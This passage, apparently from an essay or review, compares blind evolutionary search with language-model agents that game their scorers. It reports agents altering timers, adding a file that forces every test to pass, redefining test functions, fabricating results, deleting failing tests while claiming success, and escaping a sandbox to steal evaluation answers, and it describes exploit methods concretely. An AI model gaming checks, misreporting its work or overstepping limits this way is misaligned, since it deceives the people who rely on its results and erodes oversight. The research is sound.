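Neither account identifies the mutation responsible, so an explanation has to start from how GenProg works. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who built the system, describe it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). Its mutations reorder, delete or copy code already in the program, without writing new code, and a typical repair changes only one or two lines. About 30 percent of random changes to source code do no harm, so such a search can alter a program repeatedly without breaking it.

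The search therefore probably needed only a few changes to reach the target files. A human-written program may already contain instructions that remove or overwrite files, and one copied or misplaced instruction could have applied them to the wrong files. The calculation that gave a wait of 6.25 million trials assumed instead that the search had to assemble a whole sequence of commands from nothing.

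The deletion also implies that the target files were writable and that the evaluation ran each candidate with permission to delete them. If either condition had not held, the same mutation would have produced an error message and the candidate would have got its ordinary low score.

Selection could do little with this discovery because other candidates shared the benefit. Suppose a search runs 100 candidates one after another, the 30th deletes the files, and it and every later candidate get perfect scores. If the search keeps 20 of these 71 candidates at random, the one that deleted the files has a 28 percent chance of surviving, the same as each candidate that ran after it. In the next round the files are still missing, so every candidate gets a perfect score and selection no longer favours any of them. Selection therefore can't refine this kind of tampering after blind variation produces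 it. If a candidate raised only its own score, selection would favour it and its descendants would spread.

### GenProg's other candidates

GenProg also produced many undeserved scores without touching the scorer. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which use almost no processor time.

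In another case from Weimer's talk, a small web server had a fault that let attackers take control of it through POST requests, which send data to a server. The researchers supplied five tests of normal behaviour, none of which used POST, and GenProg removed the fault by removing POST altogether. When they added a sixth test, GenProg found a high-quality repair.

The strangest of these cases involved PHP, a programming language with its own test harness. The GenProg team had wrapped this harness in another one, and the two did not always interpret the number a program returns when it ends in the same way. The outer harness therefore recorded certain crashes as passed tests, and GenProg evolved a program that always crashed. This is an input exploit, although it looks like an attack on the harness. The mismatch existed before the search began, the program did nothing to alter it, and anything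 else that crashed in the same way would also have passed.

Some candidates interfered with the evaluation in ways that would not obviously raise their scores. Weimer reports programs that killed the parent shell, the process that had launched them. Others kept requesting memory until the operating system began killing processes to free some, occasionally including GenProg. Still others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers ran the programs, warned the team that it looked like a spammer.

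These candidates count against the first step in the argument for the asymmetry claim, that few variations touch the scorer, because GenProg's random edits to ordinary programs disrupted the evaluation in several ways. The second step, that incomplete or incorrect attempts earn nothing, holds up better. Killing the process that runs the tests presumably doesn't produce a good score, and of the kinds of interference that Weimer lists, only the deletion is known to have raised a score. His list is selective, comes from a part of the talk that he introduced as "the fun part", and doesn't include the number of candidates that GenProg tried.

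### Organisms that stopped replicating

One of the input exploits could easily be mistaken for deliberate concealment by an informed optimizer. It arose in Avida, the platform for digital organisms on which Lenski and colleagues evolved the EQU operation. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates without some of them also becoming faster at replicating, so he set up the isolated test described earlier, which removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

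Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because organisms that stopped replicating on the test's fixed inputs had a measured rate of zero and passed the test.

No organism needed a model of the test for this to happen. The test removed every mutant that replicated quickly during it, so the only fast mutants left were those that replicated quickly only outside the test. Organisms in Avida already read inputs for their logic tasks, so making replication depend on an input was probably a small change.

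Varying the inputs was not enough, because an organism that performed a speed-boosting task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing as slow, and about half of the organisms like it would then run faster in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

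The organisms never altered the test, and apparently could affect its result only through their own behaviour. But their case shows that blind variation can make behaviour differ between a test and normal conditions, so such a difference alone is weak evidence that an optimizer has modelled its scorer.

### A million points in *Q\*bert*

A team at the University of Freiburg trained agents to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, the kind of method that tuned the controller in the Doom task. The search found two bugs in *Q\*bert*, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies.

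In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and collects the points for killing the enemy, but the game fails to deduct a life. The player can repeat this until the researchers' limit of 100,000 frames ends the game.

The second bug was previously unknown. If the player completes the first level through a particular sequence of moves, the platforms start to blink instead of the game advancing to the next level, and the player gains huge numbers of points while hopping around almost aimlessly. The best previous score was around 24,000, and this player scored nearly a million. The game's counter resets to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times. The original developers of *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug either.

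This case is classed as borderline because Lehman and colleagues don't explain what caused it. If the moves led the game into a state that its programmers had handled badly, this is an input exploit. If they overwrote part of the game's memory, it is closer to the *Super Mario World* run. In either case, partial credit probably helped the search. A player earns points for completing the level in any way, so the search would have tried many ways of completing it before one triggered the bug.

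*Q\*bert* is a partial counterexample to the idea that blind search finds only shallow faults. The exact sequence may have been long, but most of it was ordinary play that the score already rewarded.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Blind variation can also use physical things that nobody realized it could use. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. This attempt is not among the 19 cases above. The search connected 10 transistors through a board of programmable switches, tested each design as a real circuit, and aimed for a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second.

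Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring almost never meets. In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only oscillation and the search failed to get started. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise. If a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

when f was above 60 cycles per second, and just a otherwise. Here k is a constant, f_target is the frequency he wanted, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples. The fraction is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right.

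Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The board's printed metal tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high resistance it needed to pick up a faint signal. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

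The radio is an input exploit, since the measuring equipment worked normally. It also shows that partial credit can lead a search to the wrong result. Layzell had to reward amplification to get any oscillators, and the same reward favoured circuits that amplified ambient radio signals.

In earlier experiments, Layzell found evolved circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope he was using to observe them was plugged in. Electricity was flowing through the oscilloscope to ground, which made it part of the circuit. When he simulated such a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the circuit worked.

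Here, blind variation had reached a measuring instrument without tampering with it. The oscilloscope had become part of the circuit, and it showed that circuit's behaviour correctly. It would be a mistake to expect the circuit to work without an oscilloscope. No designer had listed the oscilloscope or the computers' radio signals as parts that the search could use, and a simulation would probably have left them out.

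### What a larger search adds

If short routes to the scorer turn up by chance, a big enough search might turn up longer ones too. A comparable search in software testing is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find those that make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years' worth of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs.

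One study found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find a given set of faults. Finding additional faults in the same time requires exponentially more machines, because each new fault multiplies the number needed.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose a program has one fault that a random input triggers 1 time in 1,000, another 1 time in 2,000, another 1 time in 4,000, and so on. A search twice as fast finds the first ten faults in about half the time. But if it runs as long as the original search, it finds only about one more fault than the original did, because each fault is twice as rare as the one before.

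Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds new faults with 25,000 machines, but finds five critical ones in a month with 2.5 million. Once Google fixes those, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

If routes to a scorer vary in rarity in the same way, a larger blind search will find the easy ones sooner but add harder ones only slowly. Deleting the target files would then be typical of what blind search finds, and even with much more computing power it would still miss a route that needs eight exact commands.

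The comparison is loose. Böhme and Falk counted crashes and newly covered parts of programs, and making a program crash is much easier than making it report a false score. They also didn't run the larger searches, but estimated their results by compressing the time scale of records from real runs, assuming that the machines would share results instantly. The fuzzers weren't entirely blind either, because they kept inputs that reached new parts of a program. A search that receives only a final score lacks this feedback on partial progress. The feedback should have made rare faults easier to find, so the exponential growth in computation is, if anything, more discouraging for a search without it.

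### Eurisko's rule H59

An older program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, tampered with its own scoring while using some knowledge to guide its search. Lenat began planning it in 1976. Eurisko applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts in areas such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and it could also create and change heuristics. Each heuristic had a number called its Worth.

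Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible Worth. He could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 tampered with the data that the scorer reads. A rule that had contributed to all those discoveries would have deserved a high Worth, but H59 falsified the record of which rules had contributed. Unlike the program that deleted the target files, H59 raised only its own score.

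Eurisko's search was not blind, and Lenat thought this was essential to its success. He compared large programs to structures in unstable balance, where almost any random change causes an error. When he used Eurisko to simulate biological evolution, the simulated animals hardly improved under random mutation, but improved quickly once heuristics chose which features to change together. Le Goues and colleagues report that 30 percent of mutations were harmless, which is consistent with Lenat's result because a change can be harmless without being an improvement.

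Lenat's remedy was to break the program's knowledge into many small labelled entries, so that most changes to an entry would produce something meaningful. One kind of entry recorded which person or heuristic had created a concept. A small change to a legitimate bookkeeping rule may therefore be enough to produce a rule that writes a name in a credit list. This is a guess, because Lenat doesn't explain how H59 arose.

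Access mattered too, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added to it. He eventually set apart a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

But the same access did not make all tampering easy. Lenat also let Eurisko rewrite the code that controlled what it worked on next, so that it could improve itself, but he reports that these changes always resulted in bugs. Rewriting control code takes several changes that fit together, whereas H59 only had to add a name to a list.

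It is unclear whether Eurisko had anything that counted as a model of its own scoring. About half of the program's functions had descriptions that its heuristics could read, so it may have contained information about how it assigned Worth. Lenat doesn't report that H59, or the heuristics that produced it, used any such information.

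## Language-model agents that work out how they are scored

Lenat had to monitor Eurisko closely to find out how H59 earned its high Worth. A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and see the results. It often leaves clearer evidence of how it earned its score, because it usually writes down some of its reasoning as it works. An agent that can reach the scoring script can read and exploit it within a single attempt.

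Researchers began to report this behaviour widely in 2025. In March, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training on coding tasks to pass or skip tests without writing working code (*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*). In June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described similar behaviour during evaluations, including by OpenAI's o3.

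Two of the methods that METR found show the difference between tampering and input exploits. When the score depended on how fast a program ran, the model altered the timer. This is tampering, because the recorded time no longer came from the intended measurement. When the scorer held the correct answer in memory, the model found it there and returned it. This is an input exploit, because the model left the whole scoring process unchanged. The scorer compared the right answer with itself, so it overrated a program that would fail wherever the answer wasn't already in memory.

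Blind variation would rarely find a way to exploit a metric's misjudgments or tamper with its computation, but an agent that understands how it is scored can do either, and its choice may depend on the metric. To get a better running time without doing the work, an agent has to falsify the measurement, because the time isn't stored anywhere in advance. When the metric compares the agent's output with a correct answer, that answer is often stored somewhere, and an agent that can read it doesn't need to alter the comparison.

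*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites METR as finding reward hacking in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs by o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, METR looked for unusually high scores from o3 and inspected those runs by hand. It found hacking in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run in those families. On another set, HCAST, no score can exceed 1, so a hacked run doesn't stand out, and METR used a second model to flag suspicious runs. The 30 percent figure probably describes the tasks where METR had most reason to look, and can't be taken as a rate for everything these models do.

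Reading every run uncovered far more cases of hacking than looking for high scores had, because many attempts failed. Failed attempts are largely missing from the evidence on digital evolution, since nobody would notice a random mutation that almost deleted the answer file.

### What an agent finds when told to look

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, scores each repair by running the project's own tests. The scorer first restores the original test files in case the agent has changed them, but it keeps any new files the agent has added. Wang, Li and colleagues show that adding one nine-line file is enough to defeat this scoring. The testing software loads the file automatically, and the file changes the reported result of every test to a pass. Nearly every task then counts as solved, even though the faulty code still fails its tests.

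This is tampering with the record, and partial attempts would earn little credit because most incomplete versions of those nine lines would do nothing.

To see how common such openings are, the researchers built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent first maps how a benchmark computes its scores and where the scorer uses input controlled by the agent being tested. It then checks the benchmark for eight known kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes and refines an exploit to score as high as possible without attempting the tasks, using only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

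BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, with about 8,600 tasks in total, in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and desktop computer use. It found 219 distinct flaws. Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task, and on the tenth, AgentBench, they succeeded on one whole group of tasks. The table lists the major flaws behind these results. The last column shows whether each flaw mainly permits tampering or input exploits, a distinction the paper doesn't use.

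| Major flaw | Benchmarks | Mainly permits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench | Tampering |
| The scorer relies on results that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld | Tampering |
| The scorer runs material from the agent as code | NetArena, AgentBench | Tampering |
| The agent can reach the correct answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena | Input exploits |
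| The scorer matches text too loosely | WebArena | Input exploits |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench | Input exploits |

Eight of the ten benchmarks had a major flaw of a kind that permits tampering. One reason may be that tampering works on many tasks at once. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A shared environment tended to expose every task, whereas gaps in scoring logic usually required a separate exploit for each task. To get full marks on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by exploiting weak tests, an agent might have to find hundreds of different wrong repairs that happen to pass, but the same nine-line file works on all of the tasks.

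BenchJack had instructions to score without solving any tasks, and it started from a list of flaws that people had compiled from earlier incidents. Its results show what a directed search can find, but they are little evidence of how often an agent tries to score this way when its instructions are simply to do the task.

The same paper mentions a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied answers on SWE-bench, although nobody is known to have told it to. Its developers had claimed a score of 81.4 percent, but the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real repair in the project's history. It did this rather than tamper with the scoring, which was also possible on SWE-bench.

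### What agents do unasked

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists and nobody mentions cheating. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked in an isolated sandbox with a command line and no network connection. Their tasks included cleaning data, searching long logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. The standard environment followed common practice by leaving checking scripts and leftover grading data near the task files, where agents could read and often change them. A separate grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers, so the researchers could tell real successes from faked ones.

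Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8 percent for o3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have replaced all of these, but few other studies sort exploits by type. The largest share of exploits, 31 percent, was sequence manipulation, in which an agent skips required work and fabricates its results. Leakage, or taking answers from files the task didn't mention, made up 24 percent, and tampering 19 percent. (The caption with the tampering figure also lists tampering as the second most common category, which conflicts with the 24 percent for leakage.) The remaining 26 percent covers two more kinds of input exploit and attempts to crash or stall the grader, which also interfere with the scoring but earned no credit.

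Across all models and tasks, 6.5 percent of runs in the standard environment involved an exploit. If 19 percent of those were tampering, agents tampered in a little over 1 percent of runs. The benchmark's rules give tampering priority when a run falls into several categories, so the 19 percent figure is more likely too high than too low.

Many of the other exploits depended just as much on understanding the scorer. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script and worked out that the script checked only for a model file and some numbers in the right format, so it submitted an empty file and made the numbers up. In another task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log. It listed the contents of a folder, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Neither agent changed the scorer. By contrast, an agent that was supposed to make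 a program faster reasoned that adjusting the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without much faster code, and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". The contrast fits the idea that agents copy an answer if one is available and otherwise falsify a measurement, but three examples are too few to establish it.

Tampering was among the two main categories for only four models, o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all of which had learned to reason at length through extended reinforcement learning. Knowledge can't fully explain this pattern, although it appears to support the asymmetry claim. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 88.5 percent, and never used an exploit on the standard versions. DeepSeek-V3 exploited only 0.6 percent of tasks, even though it shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and so presumably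 much of its knowledge of software. The two differ in their later training, which seems to have changed how readily the model used what it knew.

Models also used exploits more often when honest solutions took more work. The benchmark has harder versions of its tasks with the same available exploits, and successful honest solutions to these took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates were higher on the harder versions for all thirteen models, rising from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for any single model with a rate near zero could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain increases in all thirteen.

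A study can report a split like this only if it records changes to the scorer separately. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this in a simpler setting, where agents solving programming problems could either write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. It used held-out tests and a language-model judge to look for hacking in general, and a separate check to look only for edits to the test files.

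### Attempts to find the flag

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, studied newer models on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden "flag", a string of letters and numbers. Breaking in is allowed, but only within a stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is outside that scope, or that the rules forbid, as a shortcut to the goal.

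Nobody prompted the models to cheat, and all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the shares of runs with an attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. The figures include unsuccessful attempts.

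These rates cover cheating in general, not just tampering. AISI names three common kinds of cheating. Searching the internet for the solution is an input exploit if it works, because the scorer accepts a correct flag that the model didn't earn. Probing the evaluation software to make it leak the flag is an input exploit for the same reason. The third kind, attacking a system that isn't the target, could be either an input exploit or tampering. An agent that breaks into the computer running the evaluation might copy the flag, which is an input exploit, or change which flag the scorer accepts, which is tampering. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models mostly got around the limits of their sandbox. Some of those runs may have included tampering, but the published categories don't show how many.

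The most persistent attempt came on a task that had no honest solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. A blind search limited to random changes in its answer would have remained stuck on the task.

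In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues described models moving to deeper levels of hacking as they became more capable. AISI found no clear link between capability and how often models tried to cheat, and attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models. Both findings can be right, since a more capable model might cheat no more often but use deeper levels of hacking when it does.

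Some attempts may happen because the models misunderstand the rules. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they often described the forbidden action as allowed, and AISI accepts that these answers could be sincere. Clearer wording can help. In a further version of Hoang's chess experiment, a file defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games.

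It is also hard to prove from an agent's writing that it modelled the scorer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of exploits by models that show their reasoning came with an explicit written rationale. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, because it decides for itself how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in those tests contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. An action as specific as querying the evaluation software for its solution still suggests that the model knew what the software contained.

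### Hidden tests and the Hugging Face break-in

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that a task disallowed as cheating. So many runs were in doubt that the estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated them. METR adds that the wording of its prompts may have influenced the cheating rate.

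In both of its published examples, the model tried to get hidden information about the scoring. In one task, it placed code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The first is close to tampering, because the submission made the scorer's computer do something METR hadn't intended. But if the code only read the tests, any other program would still have received the same score as before.

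In the best-known case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to The Decoder and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-in as an example of reward hacking that caused a real-world incident, citing OpenAI's technical report.

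A score obtained with stolen answers is an input exploit by the definitions used here, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents altered the evaluation. But breaking into another company's systems is far more serious than editing a test file in a sandbox. The incident supports a broader version of the asymmetry claim, because an agent can infer that an answer file exists and that it might be on another organisation's computers, while a search that receives only scores has nothing to direct it to the file.

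### Coding agents at work

In everyday programming, the tests are often the metric, and the agent usually has permission to edit them because writing tests is part of its job. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and a similar share contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

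Deleting the failing test is tampering if the tests were supposed to judge the work. The false report is a second problem, because the user reads it as a record of the result. No reinforcement-learning reward depended on the deletion or the report. The agent may have carried over a habit from training, or it may have summarised its work badly, and the session alone is not enough to tell which.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 complaints from public posts, gives a rough idea of the split between exploiting a metric and tampering with it in ordinary use. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. It labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering. One report can carry several labels, so test tampering accounts for between 13 and 21 percent of the reports with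 at least one of the three. The share of all tampering could be larger, because some metric spoofing may have involved false records.

### Cheats that spread between agents

An agent can learn an exploit by reading about it instead of working it out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

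In an evolutionary search, a rejected cheat would have disappeared, since failed candidates leave no copies. Rejection offered much less protection here, where the next agent could still see from a rejected submission what someone thought might work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down.

The behaviour also carried over to new tasks. Given a new task and an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. Vaid defines cheating as passing an automated check without doing the task properly, which could include both exploiting inputs and tampering with the metric. These figures therefore don't show whether tampering carries over as easily as input exploits do.

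### Current rates

The newest models from some developers cheat much less in tests. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covered 20 models in December 2026. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines rates from the tracker with those that Faisal and InternetUA report from the same test.

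| Model | Developer | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. A recent release date doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Gray Swan published its report on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which had a rate of 18.6 percent, only days before the one on GPT-6.2 Astra.

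These figures combine tampering with other shortcuts. Gray Swan counts agents that interfere with the scorer, reach their goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The measurement of free space was correct, but the agent had exploited a metric that left out the other team's needs. A fall in the overall rate could therefore come from fewer input exploits, less tampering or both.

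The same two Claude models had higher cheating rates on another benchmark, which is still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, against 4.1 percent for each in Gray Swan's test. In some of the runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material. These runs had at first looked like grader errors.

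The low rates may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment built to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line only reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if the effect is general, a model's rate in a recognisable test will indicate less about its behaviour elsewhere as the model gets better at recognising how people evaluate it.

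## When knowledge of the scoring leads to tampering

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of knowing about the scoring, because the models also differ in size, training and instructions. This limitation applies to AISI's comparison, which found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating. A cleaner test is to compare how often copies of one model tamper when they differ only in what they know or how they were trained.

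### Ability without inclination

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The final task, which the researchers used only for testing, let the model edit a version of its own code, including the function that calculated its reward.

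The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been 3 in 100,000, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts. The curriculum therefore probably raised the rate at least 45-fold.

The comparison model had the same opportunity and didn't use it, which suggests it lacked the inclination, though it may also have lacked some skill. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the curriculum in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, point out that its later tasks demand more technical ability as well as more willingness to deceive. A model that practises altering checklists also gets better at finding and editing files. But when Denison and colleagues trained the flattery back out of their model, it tampered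 much less, though still more than the comparison model. That retraining presumably left its skill with files intact, so inclination probably accounts for a good part of the effect.

The setup was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. Anthropic draws no conclusion from the experiment about how often 2024 models would tamper in realistic use.

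EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more cleanly separates the ability to find exploits from the inclination to use them. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, trained models on examples of 13 kinds, and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent. The exploits ranged from inserting a particular comment to altering the data from which the checker computes the right answers, so these figures mix input exploits with tampering.

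### Teaching models about exploits

Researchers can also vary what a model knows by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, written as though a particular claim were true. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues produced two sets of these documents, one saying that Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its reward and the other saying that it never does. Both sets discussed hacking but contained no examples of it.

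The researchers then gave the models simple Python problems, along with the code that would grade the answers. Comments in the code described a flaw that let an answer replace the test function. A model trained on no invented documents tried to replace the function in 0.02 percent of cases. The rate was 0.09 percent for the model trained on documents that portrayed Claude as a hacker and 0.01 percent for the one trained on documents that portrayed it as honest. Of these last two, only the model trained on the hacker documents ever succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

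The documents more likely worked by changing what the model treated as normal behaviour for a system like itself than by revealing the flaw, which all three models could read about anyway. After more realistic further training, tampering attempts fell to zero or close to it. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after further training and trained them in an environment that encouraged hacking. The models that had read the pro-hacking documents then sought reward substantially more than the others, so the documents had kept some influence that ordinary tests did not show.

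In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught some models about particular exploits through documents and others through the prompt, then trained all of them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS.

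The reproduction used the same three exploits as the original. In one, the program returns the always-equal object, which is closer to an input exploit. In another, the program exits with a success code before the tests can check anything, which interferes with running the tests. The third adds a file that turns the reported result into a pass, as on SWE-bench.

About 70,000 documents taught the models that these exploits exist. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the taught models mentioned the specific exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for untaught models. The documents changed the models' behaviour far less. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the taught models used them extremely rarely and the untaught models never did.

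During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models then learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits in plain English, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. Knowledge from documents was therefore not enough for the GPT-OSS models to learn to hack in these environments.

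Golechha and colleagues disabled the exploits in their comparison runs, so this experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have found without any teaching. They also give one rate for all three exploits together, so the results can't show whether teaching favours tampering over the always-equal object. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* relays a report that, in the original experiment, Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits without documents or prompts.

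### Discovery without teaching

Some models work out how to tamper with the scorer without being told how. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining another with the same name in its answer.

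Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run, answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the model passed by replacing the function in 79 percent of test answers, and in another 14 percent it replaced the function even though its solution was correct. These tests used different names for the function, so the model had learned something more general than to write "run_tests". A copy that trained with the loophole closed almost never tampered.

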